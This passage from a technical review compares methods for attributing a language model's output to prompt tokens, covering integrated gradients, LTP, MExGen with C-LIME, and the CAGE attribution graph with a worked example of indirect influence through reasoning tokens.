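| Qwen2.5-32B | Known 1000 | 9.79 | 5.40 | 9.10 | 31.03 |

Integrated gradients beats gradient times input in all 11 settings, often by a wide margin. It does much better on Llama and Mistral than on the Qwen models, where it is close to random on Known 1000. LTP beats integrated gradients in every setting, but Jantsch and colleagues also found that plain attention, averaged over the model, does better than LTP on IMDB with Llama-2 (31.85).

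These results are hard to reconcile with those of *Jacobian Scopes*, where gradient times input is usually as good as integrated gradients or better. The way each study combines a token's dimensions might explain the difference, because large terms of opposite sign can cancel in a signed sum but not in a norm. Consistent with this, the plain gradient is among the better methods in *Jacobian Scopes*, which takes its norm, but scores −3.27 on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B in the LTP experiments, worse than random. Differences in the models and tasks could also contribute.

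LTP, like the other one-pass methods, does not need a separate run for every unit. Jantsch and colleagues timed it against activation patching, which overwrites one part of the model's internal activity at a time and, like masking, needs a forward pass for each. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, activation patching took 5,371 seconds and LTP took 129. Neither the LTP nor the Jacobian Scopes experiments included single-word masking of the prompt.

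### From sentences to words

Scoring every word separately in a prompt of several thousand words takes a lot of computation, and a reader may not want that many scores. Like AttriBoT, MExGen scores large units first, such as paragraphs or sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those.

AttriBoT discards the low-scoring paragraphs before the next stage. MExGen keeps the remaining sentences in the text as whole units, so the words still have their full context, but each run takes longer.

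The framework can score the units in several ways. The simplest is to leave out one unit at a time. Another is C-LIME, a version of LIME adapted to models that take a lot of computing to run. Ordinary LIME uses thousands of altered copies of the text, however short it is, and often removes a large part of it. C-LIME uses about 5 to 10 copies per unit, or 200 to 400 runs for a document of 40 sentences. It also removes only a few units at once, which keeps the copies close to the original and makes them less unusual as inputs.

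Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarizing documents and answering questions about them. It gave more faithful scores than the available alternatives, including asking a language model to rank the parts of its own context by importance. This held even for a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3. Some measures that compare only the text of the answers gave scores close to those based on log-probabilities, so attribution may be possible without access to probabilities.

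### Tracing an answer through the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The prompt may then affect the answer mainly through those steps, and scores that connect the answer directly to the prompt miss this indirect effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this problem with CAGE, a framework that works with any method of scoring tokens.

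CAGE scores the influence of every earlier token on each generated token, including earlier tokens that the model generated itself. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier tokens to later ones.

Suppose a prompt has two words, and the model writes one reasoning token and then an answer.

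| | Prompt word 1 | Prompt word 2 | Reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the reasoning token | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Prompt word 2 has three times as much direct influence on the answer as prompt word 1 (0.3 compared with 0.1). But the reasoning token accounts for the other 0.6, and that token was itself influenced mostly by word 1 (0.8, compared with 0.2 for word 2). Including this indirect influence gives word 1 a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and word 2 a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so word 1 has more influence overall.

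With more reasoning tokens, the calculation has to cover every route from the prompt to the answer. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, the total influences are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. $A^2$ covers routes with one token in between, $A^3$ covers routes with two, and so on. The sum always ends because a token can influence only later tokens.

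Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using multi-step reasoning tasks. CAGE improved the results by up to 40% on average and 134% in the best case, compared with adding up the direct scores from five attribution methods.

The graph needs a row of scores for every generated token, which takes less computation with masking than with integrated gradients. For a 500-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, masking each token once takes about 1,500 forward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes about 50,000 backward passes. Walker and Ewetz reduce the computation by scoring whole sentences instead of tokens.

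Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative values can make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph, but this discards the words that counted against a step in the reasoning. Dividing the scores by their sum shows how a token's influence divides among its sources, but not how much those sources mattered. For example, if two prompt words have scores of only 0.01 and 0.03 for a reasoning token that the model would have written anyway, their influences become 0.25 and 0.75.
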